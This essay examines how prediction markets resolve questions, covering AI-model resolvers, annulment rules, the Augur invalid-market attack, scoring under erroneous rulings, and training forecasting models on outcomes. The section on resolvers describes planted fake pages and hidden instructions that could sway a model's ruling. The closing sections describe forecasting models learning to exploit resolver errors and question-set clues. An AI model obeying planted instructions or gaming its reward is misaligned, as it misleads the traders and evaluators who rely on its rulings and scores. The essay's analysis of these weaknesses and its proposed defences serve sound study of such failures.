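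The first round was supposed to repeat the independent experiment exactly, but the paper has separate prompts for the two setups, and a difference in wording could have caused the drop. The experiment is therefore not good evidence that debate causes a seven-point drop, though it is reasonable evidence that debate doesn't help, since the changes of mind were about as likely to be wrong as right.

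Kota contrasts this with earlier research in which debate among three models raised arithmetic accuracy from about 70% to 95%. The contrast makes sense, even if the seven points don't, because a model can check another's arithmetic line by line but has no comparable way to check whether "perform" includes dancing.

### Sending doubtful cases to a person

Disagreement among the models is still a useful warning. Kota sorted the questions by whether the three independent answers agreed and whether the models' average confidence reached the median of 0.91.

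| Independent answers | Higher confidence | Lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 97.87% right (563 questions) | 75.42% right (415 questions) |
| Two against one | 56.52% right (46 questions) | 58.18% right (165 questions) |

The proposed rule accepts the models' answer only when they agree with high confidence and sends all other questions to people. The models would have settled 47% of the 1,189 questions in this set, with 12 errors. At 13 minutes per question, a person would need about 136 hours for the remaining 626, compared with 258 hours for the full set. If the person made no mistakes, the combined error rate would be about 1%.

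Accepting every unanimous answer would cover 82% of the questions, but it would include the 114 that all the models got wrong in the same way. The models' confidence helped to separate these mistakes from correct rulings, but it made no difference when the models disagreed.

Kota chose the cut-off and measured the result on the same questions. The cut-off is the median, which is a natural choice, so the result probably isn't due to overfitting. But a platform with fewer sports questions could see lower accuracy or have to send far more than half of its questions to people. Kota's models also had to answer yes or no even when the sources contained only old forecasts. Letting them answer "not enough evidence", as Kota recommends, should expose some of the shared mistakes that the rule misses.

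A 2% error rate is also high for a large exchange. On a million markets like these, the rule would settle about 474,000 automatically and get about 10,000 of them wrong. A model's ruling therefore needs a challenge period before anyone is paid, as a human proposer's answer does on Polymarket. A person should also check the outcome when large sums are at stake, such as $50 million in bets, even if three models agree.

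### When people know that a model will rule

Nobody was trying to fool the resolver in the accuracy tests. Traders with money on the answer would have a reason to try, and publishing a false web page costs almost nothing.

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a spoof article on his own website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that within a day Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were repeating the claim, although Anthropic's Claude was not. The spoof worked partly because nobody else had written about the subject. A resolver judging a contract on an obscure event may also find only one page, with nothing to compare it with.

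Invented news can also sway models on serious subjects. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) found that a single fake article reversed 74% to 82% of the forecasts that had opposed it. A resolver should be harder to fool than a forecaster, because after a real event it can find real reports. But most questions resolve no, often because nothing happened. There may then be no true report to contradict a false one, so the resolver has to notice that only one outlet has the story.

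People can publish false pages without meaning to. Polymarket publishes AI-written timelines beside some of its markets, and Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket's AI Is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* found that they cited Associated Press articles that did not exist. The timelines don't determine how markets resolve, but a resolver that searches the web could use one as evidence.

Traders could also argue their case to the model, if the platform accepts submissions. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* acknowledges that models tend to favor whichever framing sounds more confident, so better writers would have an advantage. A page or submission might even contain instructions to the model, perhaps hidden from human readers.

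Having several models read the same search results offers little protection against a planted page, because they all see it. Kota suggests that a false source might convince two models but not the third, and that the disagreement would then send the question to a person. That would help only against a fairly unconvincing fake. It seems safer to limit the model to sources named in the criteria, require two reports, neither copied from the other, and save every page the model reads so that a challenger can inspect it.

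### Fixing the model before trading opens

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, wants traders to know exactly which model will be used to resolve their contract. a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* proposes that whoever creates a market choose a dated version of a model, the prompt and the sources the model may use, and record them on the blockchain. Traders could inspect these records before buying. After the event, the recorded model would run with the recorded prompt, and its answer would determine who gets paid.

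Nobody could then change the rules halfway through or bribe the judge. Hall accepts that the model would make mistakes but argues that being predictable matters more than being perfect, since traders can price in the model's tendencies.

Another advantage is that traders could test the model on hypothetical cases before the event. For Polymarket's 2024 Venezuelan market, they could have asked it what to do if the electoral council declared Maduro the winner and foreign governments disputed the count. The wording would have been just as poor, but traders would have had a much better idea of how the resolver would read it.

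The proposal doesn't fix bad criteria. Hall cites a contract on when the 2025 US government shutdown would end, which depended on the government personnel office's website. Trump signed the funding bill on November 12, but the office did not update the site until the next day, so traders who had picked the 12th lost. A model that followed the contract would have ruled the same way.

A model's predictability also helps people cheat. Gensyn, which is developing a system of this kind, concedes that a model's errors often follow patterns people can learn, which makes attacks cheap. In one of Kota's questions, on whether "Star" would appear on a Taylor Swift album, a model mistook a word in the lyrics for the name of a performer. Someone who knew that a model tended to make this kind of mistake could write a contract around it and bet on the wrong answer.

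Another objection, from Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets*, is that the same model and prompt can give different answers on different runs, so the loser of a large bet could rerun the model and win. Bosse and colleagues' two identically prompted Gemini agents disagreed with each other on 70 of 1,499 questions, or about 5%. In the study by Wen and colleagues, Qwen Max gave the same answer in all three runs for 96% of the disputed markets, but GPT-4o did so for only 64%.

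Engineers can remove this variation. Bankless describes a system from EigenAI that produced identical output in 10,000 test runs by using the same type of graphics chip and modified mathematical software. The evidence has to stay the same too, since a search may return different pages from one day to the next. But a repeatable answer is not necessarily a better one. If a model would answer yes in 55% of ordinary runs, fixing every detail just repeats an answer that could almost as easily have gone the other way. Running the model ten times and sending the question to a person when the answers are mixed would make better use of the variation.

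Models also go out of date during long contracts. A contract that committed to GPT-4o would have used a resolver that matched 78% of UMA's rulings, while newer models matched 88% to 90%. A company that runs a model on its own servers may withdraw it before the contract ends. The contract could include a rule for choosing a successor, but that would reduce the certainty that committing to one model was meant to provide.

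### Letting voters overturn the model

Gensyn would keep a token-weighted vote as an appeal, but would require a large majority, α, to overturn the model. If the model is right, an attacker needs a share α of the votes to change the ruling. If the model is wrong, an attacker who likes the wrong answer needs only about 1 − α to stop honest voters from correcting it. With ε as the model's error rate, Gensyn measures the system's vulnerability as the larger of

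(1 − ε)(1 − α) and εα

Each term multiplies the chance of one of these situations by how easy the attack would be. The two are equal when α = 1 − ε, which gives the lowest vulnerability, ε(1 − ε). For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, voters would need 95% to overturn it, and the vulnerability would be 4.75%. At the 17% error rate of Kota's majority vote, the figures are 83% and about 14%. Gensyn shows that if traders can influence the first answer, no threshold brings the worst case below 50%. (It describes UMA's current threshold as a simple majority, although UMA requires 65% of staked tokens.)

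A 95% threshold would make the appeal nearly useless for correcting mistakes. Anyone with slightly more than 5% of the votes could keep a wrong ruling in place, and UMA's largest holders have far more than that. The calculation also assumes that every honest voter knows the right answer. On a question like whether Zelensky wore a suit, honest voters would split, and the language model's ruling would stand whatever it was. Gensyn reasonably thinks clearer contracts are a better solution to such ambiguity, but ambiguous contracts are the ones that most need an appeal.

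### Platforms that use model resolvers

Gensyn's own platform, Delphi, has gone furthest. It launched in April 2026 and settles every market with an AI model that the market's creator chooses in advance, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform*. a16z crypto, which published Hall's proposal, is also an investor in Gensyn.

Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* describes two kinds of model the creator can pick. A cloud model, such as GPT-5.3 or Claude 4.6, can search the web, but nobody can reproduce its ruling exactly. The other kind runs in Gensyn's own software, where anyone can repeat the computation and get an identical result, but the creator looks up the data by hand and adds it to the prompt.

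Gensyn's example is a market on whether oil will rise above $120. If the creator enters the true price of $107, the model returns "no", and the receipt proves that it processed that figure correctly. If the creator enters a false price of $121, the model returns "yes", and the receipt is just as valid. The receipt verifies the model's processing of the figure, which was the step least likely to go wrong in so simple a case. Traders still have to trust the creator, much as they do on Manifold, although they can check the figure against the named source.

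UMA has been more cautious. At its announcement in June 2025, UMA's Truth Bot posted its recommendations publicly but did not submit them to the oracle. UMA said it wanted AI to propose answers and people to decide disputes. That division seems sensible because most proposals are routine and a person can still challenge a bad one.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the models released in late 2026. The most recent models in the three studies date from late 2025, and Kota's were small or old even then, so the published accuracy figures are probably too low for current systems. Better models should make fewer mistakes with dates and should search again when the first results don't answer the question. They will help less where the criteria leave a key term undefined, because better reading can't establish whether Cardi B "performed" under a contract that doesn't define the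 word.

A platform could test how well a language model resolves questions at little cost. It could run a current model alongside its human resolvers for a few months, record the model's ruling before the official one, and have outsiders review every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements. The sample would help reveal cases where the model and the human resolvers made the same mistake.

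## Annulments, wrong rulings and their effect on scores

When the criteria don't give a clear answer, the platform has five main options for handling traders' money and forecasters' scores. Suppose a trader bought a yes share for 80 cents before anyone noticed that the question was unclear.

| How the platform closes the question | What the trader gets | What the method rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Annuls it and returns all stakes | 80 cents | Finding an ambiguity after losing |
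| Pays both sides equally | 50 cents | Buying whichever side is cheap |
| Pays a fraction, such as 70% yes | 70 cents | Predicting how the resolver will weigh the evidence |
| Settles at the last price | Whatever the share last sold for | Moving the price just before trading stops |
| Forces a yes or no | $1 or nothing | Predicting the resolver, or lobbying |

Returning the stakes is hard once shares have been resold, though it seems the most neutral of these. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from a guide to the blockchain market Augur, gives an example in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Alice pays 100 ether for 100 yes shares and 100 no shares, then sells the no shares to Bob for 30. Bob sells them to Carol for 50 and leaves. Alice has now spent 70 ether and Carol 50, but the market holds only 100, so it can't refund them both in full. Bob has the other 20. Manifold, which controls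 its users' accounts, can take back a profit like Bob's. According to *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a post on the site, this always surprises people who had predicted a price movement correctly and cashed out.

Refunds also invite cheating. The post describes someone who creates the question "Will aliens arrive by Christmas?" and bets everything on yes. If aliens arrive, the creator wins, and if they don't, the creator points out that the question never specified *extraterrestrial* aliens and suggests refunding everyone. A commenter describes a version for ordinary traders, who notice an ambiguity, say nothing, buy the side that pays more, and demand a refund if the ruling goes against them.

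Paying a fraction can let traders go on treating the price as the probability of the event. If the resolver pays 70 cents only in cases where there really is a 70% chance that the event happened, yes shares pay the right amount on average. Equal payment lacks this property because it pays 50 cents however the evidence leans. But the accuracy of a fraction depends on the judgment of the person who picks it, and anyone with a bet has a reason to argue over every percentage point. Settling at the last price, as Kalshi did for Khamenei and Cardi B, lets whoever trades last set the fraction instead of the resolver.

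Forcing an answer instead of annulling the question keeps the full reward for both reading the rules closely and lobbying. When the criteria don't cover what happened, it also produces rulings that are wrong about half the time by anyone's reading.

### Annulment on Metaculus and the Kyiv question

Metaculus has no stakes to return, so nobody receives a score when its administrators annul a question or rule it Ambiguous. Metaculus tries to avoid questions that can only end in yes or annulment, such as "Is any government hiding a crashed alien spacecraft?" A leak could establish a yes, but nothing could establish a no, so an administrator who can't find evidence might eventually annul the question. Anyone who had said 99% would therefore either score well or receive no score.

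In 2022 Metaculus had a question about Russian troops in Kyiv. Russian forces reached the edge of the city that February, and Ukraine reported small groups of them inside it, but Russia never captured Kyiv and had withdrawn its forces from the region by early April. On May 8 a second question opened on whether the first would resolve ambiguously. It drew 28 forecasters, according to Metaculus (2022), and resolved yes.

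The community's forecast on the second question was 50%, and its score was −0.5 on a scale where saying 50% throughout earns zero. The forecasters had no idea how the administrators would rule. Their forecast was still useful, because readers could see that the main question had about an even chance of never resolving yes or no. Without the second question, readers would have found it much harder to separate doubts about the war from doubts about the ruling.

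### Augur's invalid markets

In Augur's first version, if the token holders who reported outcomes found a market invalid, every share paid the same amount, whichever outcome it backed. Augur's white paper, *Augur*, by Peterson, Krug and colleagues (2015), defines an invalid market as one where no listed outcome is correct or where the wording is ambiguous or subjective. *Getting Started*, from the same guide as Alice and Bob's example, gives the payment as half an ether per share in a yes-or-no market.

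A 5-cent share in an outcome with almost no chance of happening pays 50 cents if the market is ruled invalid. Buying it breaks even when the chance of invalidity is 10%, since 0.10 × $0.50 = $0.05. Someone who deliberately wrote the market to be ruled invalid may know that the chance is far higher.

Even without cheating, equal payment distorts prices. If v is the chance of invalidity and p is the chance of the event in a valid market, a yes share is worth

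(1 − v)p + v/2

With v at 10%, a contract on an event with a 2% chance is worth 6.8 cents, and one on an event with a 98% chance is worth 93.2 cents. Every price moves toward 50 cents, and an outsider can't tell how much of the movement comes from doubts about the wording.

The best-known attack was on a market about the price of ether at the end of March 2019. Its three outcomes were below $100, $100 to $1,000, and above $1,000. Ether was trading at around $140, so the middle outcome looked like easy money. But the market expired at 17:59 UTC on March 31, and its details asked for the price at the end of that day, six hours later. Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange, described how the attack worked:

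1. The attacker created the market with this flaw in it.
2. The attacker traded between several accounts to make the market look busy. Few people used Augur, so this was enough to put it near the top of the list.
3. The attacker sold shares in the middle outcome at a price that seemed like a bargain but was well above the one-third of an ether they would pay if the market was invalid.
4. After the market expired, the attacker hoped that the token holders would find it invalid.

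If the attacker sold at 0.80 ether, they put up the other 0.20 and received one share in each of the two outcomes with no real chance of winning. An invalid ruling would turn that 0.20 into 0.67 and shrink the buyer's 0.80 to 0.33, so at that price the attack was profitable if the chance of an invalid ruling was above 30%. By Binance's estimate, buyers of the middle outcome had put in nearly twice as much as the people betting against them, so an invalid ruling would have cost the buyers about half their money and doubled the attackers'.

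Augur's defense was a validity bond, which a market's creator lost if the market was invalid and which was supposed to rise when too many markets were invalid. Joey Krug, one of Augur's developers, said that the target was 1% invalid markets but the rate was then 10%, according to Brave New Coin's *Augur scam highlights ‘code is law’ vulnerability of prediction markets*. The bond also didn't depend on how much people had bet, so an attacker posted the same amount for a flawed market with thousands of ether in it as for one with none. CryptoSlate's *Binance uncovers design flaw attack for Augur prediction markets* reports that Krug added that nearly all of the invalid markets came from one person. He meant this to be reassuring, but it also shows how little the bond did to stop that person. The same address had already opened a market for April with a similar flaw.

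The token holders could have ruled such markets valid whenever the intended answer was obvious. They had more or less done this in a market of over $2 million on which party would control the US House of Representatives after the 2018 elections, which resolved to the Democrats even though it expired in December, before the new House took office. The guide argues against doing this regularly, because scammers study the rules most closely and would adapt to any new exception, and because traders can allow for a strange rule only if it is applied predictably. That seems right, but a rule that pays people to write bad questions is worth changing even if the token holders apply it predictably.

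In its second version, announced in 2019 and launched in July 2020, Augur changed the payouts and made "Invalid" an outcome that people could trade. According to Augur's *Trading FAQ*, if a market is invalid, each Invalid share pays one DAI, a token worth about a dollar, and all other shares pay nothing. The 5-cent share in a hopeless outcome is then worthless whether the market is valid or invalid.

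The change also makes prices easier to interpret. If Invalid trades at 10 cents, yes at 72 and no at 18, the prices imply an 80% chance (72/90) of the event if the market is valid. Traders who worry about the wording can buy Invalid shares as insurance. An attacker can still write a flawed market and buy Invalid while it is cheap, but the purchases raise its price, and Augur used that price to hide risky markets from its main list.

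This change costs honest traders money. Someone with a yes share used to get half an ether back from an invalid market and now gets nothing. Augur's grounds for invalidity also include technicalities, such as naming the resolution source in the details but not in the title. A trader who is right about the event but doesn't buy the insurance can therefore lose everything because the source was named in the wrong place. Some newer platforms use the older approach. CalledIt's *Invalid Markets* describes a payment of 50 cents a share as a refund, but says that some people will get back less than they spent.

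### How annulment changes the best forecast

Forecasters lose nothing when a site annuls a question, so they might think they can ignore the possibility. They can do so only if annulment is equally likely whether or not the event happens. Let p be the probability of the event, v₁ the probability of annulment if it happens, and v₀ the probability of annulment if it doesn't. A forecaster who states r gets a Brier score only if the question survives, and the expected contribution to their total is

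p(1 − v₁)(1 − r)² + (1 − p)(1 − v₀)r²

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives the best forecast:

r = p(1 − v₁) / [p(1 − v₁) + (1 − p)(1 − v₀)]

This is the probability of the event *given that the question gets a ruling*. Take p = 0.5, v₁ = 0.4 and v₀ = 0.05. Out of 1,000 such questions, the event happens in 500, of which 300 get a ruling, and doesn't happen in the other 500, of which 475 get a ruling. The event therefore happened in 300 of the 775 questions with a ruling, so the best forecast is about 39%. A forecaster who honestly says 50% scores 0.25 on average, while one who says 39% scores 0.237. That difference is nearly as large as the one between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 in the test by Bosse and colleagues.

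The same formula gives the break-even price in a market that returns stakes. It also gives the Manifold post's rule of thumb that annulment may be the least unfair choice if the ambiguity was equally likely to arise under either answer. In that case v₁ equals v₀, the two factors cancel, and the best forecast is p. In the alien scam, the creator annuls only if no aliens come, so v₀ is close to 1 and a yes share is worth nearly a dollar however unlikely aliens are.

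Annulment can also depend on the market price. Suppose someone asks traders on Manifold whether they would be happy with a virtual-reality headset, and promises to annul the question if the market price persuades them not to buy one. A trader who thinks the chance of happiness is 10% has little reason to bet on no. If other traders agree, the price falls, the person doesn't buy the headset and the trader gets a refund. If the price recovers and the person buys the headset and likes it, the trader loses. Pessimists therefore stay away, and the price is too high to be a good guide. The post suggests settling at the market price when there is no purchase. A manipulator could then bet on no until the price reached 1% and collect the difference, but would risk the person buying the headset anyway.

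Annulment does no harm if forecasters are told about it in advance and can reason about the condition that triggers it. Metaculus has paired questions on the probability of one event if another happens and if it doesn't, and it annuls whichever half doesn't apply. The best forecast for each half is then the conditional probability. Problems arise when the condition is unstated. The racehorse Forte was a contender for the 2023 Kentucky Derby until officials withdrew him that morning. Commenters on the Manifold post disagree about whether a question on his winning should have resolved no or been voided, as is common in horse betting. "Will he run and win?" and "Will he win if he runs?" are both reasonable questions, but they have different answers.

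A reader who knew v₁ and v₀ could convert the 39% back to 50%. But annulled questions have no rulings to sort them by, so estimating the two rates requires working out what happened in each question. That is possible when only the wording was at fault, but not when nobody knows the facts, as in the cases that Metaculus rules Ambiguous.

### How wrong rulings change the best forecast

An annulled question drops out of the record, whereas a wrong ruling stays in it and counts as much as a correct one. Let a be the chance that the resolver rules no when the event happened, and b the chance that it rules yes when the event didn't. A yes ruling can come about in two ways, so its probability is

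q = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

With p = 0.9, a = 0.1 and b = 0.02, q is 0.81 + 0.002, or 0.812. A forecaster who states r has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q) + (r − q)². Stating 90%, the true probability of the event, gives an expected score of 0.160, which is worse than the 0.153 from stating 81.2%.

The penalty can be much larger under the logarithmic score, which charges a forecaster minus the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the answer that the resolver chose. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) analyzes a simple case. True probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the resolver reverses a fraction η of its rulings at random. A forecaster who always states the true probability expects to lose ½ + η per question. The same forecaster does better by never going below t or above 1 − t, and the best cut-off is

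t = 2η / (1 + 2η)

If 5% of the rulings are wrong, t is about 9%, so the forecaster should say 91% for events that are certain. This lowers the average loss of 0.55 by only 0.005, but that average includes many questions near 50%, where the cut-off makes no difference. For an event that is certain to happen, a forecaster who says 99.9% expects to lose 0.35, almost all of it from the 5% of cases where the resolver is wrong, while one who says 91% expects to lose 0.21. A benchmark with many nearly certain questions and a careless resolver therefore rewards forecasters for understating their confidence. *Pitfalls* cites an error rate of 1% to 5% for questions that an AI search tool resolved.

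### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, the evaluator can change the score so that forecasters don't have to change their forecasts. In *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2022), Liu, Wang and Chen give a correction that works with the Brier score, the logarithmic score or any other rule that rewards honesty. Write S₁ for the score a forecast would get if the event happened and S₀ for its score if the event didn't. The corrected scores are

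after a yes ruling: [(1 − b)S₁ − aS₀] / (1 − a − b)

after a no ruling: [(1 − a)S₀ − bS₁] / (1 − a − b)

If the event happened, the resolver rules yes with probability 1 − a and no with probability a, so the expected score is the sum of the two corrected scores weighted by those probabilities. In the numerator, the S₀ coefficients are −a(1 − a) and +a(1 − a), which cancel. The S₁ coefficients sum to (1 − a)(1 − b) − ab, which equals 1 − a − b, the same as the denominator. The expected score is therefore S₁. If the event didn't happen, the same steps give S₀. On average, forecasters get the scores they would have got from a resolver that never erred.

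For the forecaster who said 90%, S₁ is 0.01 and S₀ is 0.81. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.02, the corrected score is −0.081 after a yes ruling and 0.828 after a no. An ordinary Brier score can't be negative, but this negative score offsets the high score the forecaster gets when the event happens and the resolver misses it. Over many events that happen, 90% of the rulings are yes and 10% are no, so the corrected score averages 0.01.

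The correction multiplies the variance of the scores by 1/(1 − a − b)², which is 1.29 in this example, so the evaluator needs 29% more questions for the same precision. As a + b approaches 1, the rulings carry almost no information about the events, and no practical number of questions is enough.

*Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) describes a milder alternative, adjusting the forecast before scoring it. The evaluator converts the forecaster's 90% to the 81.2% chance of a yes ruling and scores that. Forecasters still get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and the scores are less erratic. But scores remain worse on questions with unreliable rulings, so a forecaster who answers mostly political questions can't be fairly compared with one who answers only football questions.

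Both methods need a and b, and evaluators rarely have good estimates of either. The expert who checked 100 rulings for Bosse and colleagues found only one missed event and one false yes. About 30 of the 100 events had happened, so the estimate of a, the rate of missed events, is one in 30, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.1% to 17%. The rates also vary by subject, so a single average would overcorrect sports questions and undercorrect company questions.

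Correcting scores with the wrong error rates can do more harm than not correcting them. Suppose an evaluator corrects for a miss rate of a = 0.1, but the resolver never misses an event. A forecaster who believes an event has a 90% chance would get the best expected score by saying 100%.

The rates can also be estimated without knowing any of the true answers, as Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show. They use other people's forecasts as a stand-in for the truth, but the same idea could be applied to three resolvers with similar error rates. If the event happens in a share s of the questions, then

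one resolver rules yes in s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b of them,

two given resolvers both rule yes in s(1 − a)² + (1 − s)b²,

and all three rule yes in s(1 − a)³ + (1 − s)b³.

The evaluator can count all three fractions, which leaves three equations in three unknowns. The evaluator then only needs to know whether the event happened in more or less than half of the questions. In the 2022 paper, the researchers tested their forecast-based method on 14 sets of real human forecasts. The scores it produced without any outcomes reflected people's true accuracy better than those of rival methods.

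The equations hold only if the resolvers make their mistakes independently. If three resolvers read the same misleading article and always agree, the three fractions are identical and the solution is a = 0 and b = 0, which would mean that the resolvers never make mistakes. The three language models that Kota tested were wrong together far more often than chance would predict, so estimates based on their agreement would greatly overstate their accuracy.

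### When wrong rulings change a ranking

Wrong rulings can change the ranking of forecasters even when they occur at random, because they penalize bolder forecasts more. Suppose a set of events each have a 98% chance. Ana says 98% every time and Ben says 90%. With perfect rulings, Ana's average Brier score is better by (0.98 − 0.90)², or 0.0064. If the resolver reverses 5% of its rulings at random, it rules yes 93.2% of the time. Ben's forecast is 3.2 percentage points from that figure and Ana's is 4.8, so Ben's average score is better by 0.0013. Adding questions only makes the wrong ranking more certain.

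*Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) warns of the same problem in fields like weather forecasting, where instruments have errors. The forecast that scores best against the measurements may not be closest to the truth.

A fairly simple calculation shows how much error a ranking can withstand. Reversing one ruling changes the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores by twice the gap between their forecasts. In the test by Bosse and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5 by 0.015 per question, or a total of about 22 points over 1,499 questions. An error rate of 5% would mean 75 wrong rulings. Correcting them would erase the lead only if every error had favored Gemini and the two models' forecasts differed by an average of 15 percentage points on those questions. Errors in random directions would mostly cancel, typically moving the total by only two or three points.

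Errors in the rulings may favor Gemini 3 Pro, because it also powered the agents that made most of them. If it misreads a rule the same way when forecasting and when resolving, it will be scored as correct despite the mistake. Its first place still looks safe, because the expert found only two reversed answers in 100 rulings. At that rate, the models would have to be about 37 points apart on the affected questions for such errors to explain its lead.

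GPT-5's lead of 0.006 over its smaller version, GPT-5 Mini, is less secure. At a 5% error rate, a difference of 6 points in the wrong direction would be enough to erase it. Bosse and colleagues report that GPT-5 came out ahead in 99.1% of the samples they redrew from their questions. That figure accounts for chance in which questions they asked but assumes every ruling was correct, so adding the uncertainty about the rulings would lower it.

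### Scores under several plausible rulings

An exchange can pay out on only one ruling, but a forecasting site can calculate scores under any number of them. Weather researchers already do something similar. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) compares forecasts using two datasets that give different past temperatures. It calculates corrected scores twice, treating each dataset in turn as the truth. It also explains why one dataset is probably closer to the truth, so reporting both sets of scores doesn't have to imply that they are equally good.

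Suppose Ana and Ben have also entered a tournament with 20 questions. On the 19 clear ones, Ana's average score is 0.150 and Ben's is 0.140. The last question is whether Zelensky wore a suit. Ana said 90% and Ben said 50%.

| Ruling on the suit | Ana's average | Ben's average | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.143 | 0.146 | Ana |
| No | 0.183 | 0.146 | Ben |
| Annulled | 0.150 | 0.140 | Ben |

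The table shows that whether Ben scores better depends on what counts as a suit, which has little to do with forecasting ability. Publishing only the official result would make him look like the better forecaster.

An evaluator can test whether disputed questions could change the order of two people without trying every combination of yes and no, of which ten questions have 1,024. The evaluator gives each disputed question the answer that hurts the leader most relative to the rival. If the leader still comes out ahead, no other combination would change the order. Annulments need a separate check because they change the number of questions in each average.

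Deciding which rulings are plausible is the hard part, since anyone with a bad score has a reason to call a question disputed. The evaluator should list the plausible rulings before calculating any scores, preferably from objections that people raised while the question was open. Metaculus already demands stronger evidence for complaints about a question's wording if nobody raised them before the question closed.

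For a clear mistake, the site should correct the ruling and recalculate the scores, as Metaculus sometimes does. A few of its questions are written to use an early election result first and the final one later. Reviewing only the rulings that people complain about would miss most errors that favor popular forecasts. Reviewing a random sample of the other rulings would catch some of these errors. Prize money is harder to take back than points, so a tournament should wait until the review is over to pay it, and could split a prize if two plausible rulings would give it to different people.

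## Using later outcomes to train and grade AI systems

Developers can also use the scores that rank forecasters to train them. A model states a probability, a resolver later rules on the question, and a program turns the ruling into a reward used to adjust the model. Because training pushes the model toward whatever raises its score, the model may get better at predicting events, but it may also learn to exploit any differences between what happened and how the resolver ruled.

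### How a ruling becomes a reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. For forecasting, it works roughly like this:

1. The model reads a question and some news from before a cutoff date.
2. It works through the question several times, often four, and ends each attempt with a probability.
3. Once there is a ruling, a program gives each attempt a reward, typically the Brier score with a minus sign in front.
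4. The program compares each reward with the group's average and adjusts the model to produce above-average attempts more often.

Most researchers use events that took place after the model's training data ended, so the outcomes are already known but weren't in that data.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) found in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* that small details of this procedure can change what it rewards. A popular version of step 4 divides each difference from the average by the group's standard deviation, which puts all questions on the same scale. Suppose an event has a 90% chance and the model tries the answers 90% and 100%. If the event happens, 100% scores 0.01 higher. If it doesn't, 100% scores 0.19 lower, so 90% is the better answer on average. After the division, the two gaps are the same size. Training then pushes the model toward certainty,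 because 100% scores higher nine times out of ten.

Training with the division can make a model overconfident even if every ruling is correct. A model trained with it put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% for one trained without it. The first model also gave a probability of exactly zero to Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event.

### Where the rulings come from

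Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a model on Polymarket's rulings for 10,000 finished yes-or-no questions. For each question, they picked a random date while it was open and gave the model headlines from before that date. A later run added about 100,000 machine-written questions. They tested the model on 1,265 more recent Polymarket questions, dropping any whose headlines gave away later news. With seven forecasts combined per question, their fairly small model scored 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1 and 0.151 for Polymarket's own prices. Because the model learned from Polymarket's rulings, a mistake like the one on Ukraine's minerals would have counted as the truth.

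For *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues used a language model to write forecasting questions from about 248,000 news articles. The model wrote up to three questions that each article answered, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by July 17, 2025. The answer had to be a short phrase copied from the article, so the newspaper's report determined which answer counted as correct. A second model rejected 60% of the questions, mostly because the article didn't clearly settle them. More than 40% of the questions it selected contained the answer in their own text. Further filtering left 52,000 of the original 745,000 questions. A model that could read the source article answered 95% of these correctly, so most of the recorded answers were probably right.

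Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question. Training helped once the researchers removed the leaked answers, and 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than 30,000 with only the leaks removed. On 302 new questions, the final model had a better Brier score than an OpenAI model about 15 times its size. Xu (2026) notes in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that the model has not been tested with real money or in expert tournaments.

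In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to resolve 5,620 questions from later news, and discarded any it couldn't resolve with high confidence. The resolver had no access to the forecasts. On 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, training improved the forecaster's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. The score before training was barely better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%, so some of the gain may come from learning that most questions resolve no. If 30% of these questions resolved yes, which is typical of Metaculus, a forecaster that always said 30% would have scored 0.21.

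*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on events that had not yet happened. Every evening the system posed 500 questions due to resolve the next day, stored the models' forecasts, and looked up the answers about 24 hours later. Three small models generally improved over eight days. On average, 36% of the questions had no usable answer by then, and the system discarded them. The discarded questions are unlikely to be a random sample, since a postponed match, for example, is more likely to lack an answer. The models therefore learned to estimate the probability of an event given that its result would be available on time.

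Training on outcomes now lets fairly cheap models match leading ones. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) reports that training on about 10,000 questions raised the score of an open model from OpenAI from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro, on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a small model trained on about 2,100 questions scored 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. The test had only 265 questions, far too few to separate scores this close, but the small model cost about a twentieth as much to run.

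### When the system controls only its probability

A forecaster can raise its score in several ways without learning anything more about the events it predicts. Bosse and colleagues call forecasting a "robust and ungameable measure of general intelligence", and they have a point, because a forecaster can't change who wins an election.

A model can score well by exploiting clues in the question set. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, the researchers trained a small language model from 2021 on four-choice questions that another team had generated from news articles. The model had no access to news, yet it got up to 80% right, compared with 25% for guessing. News articles mostly describe things that happened, so if a question asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, the answer is probably yes.

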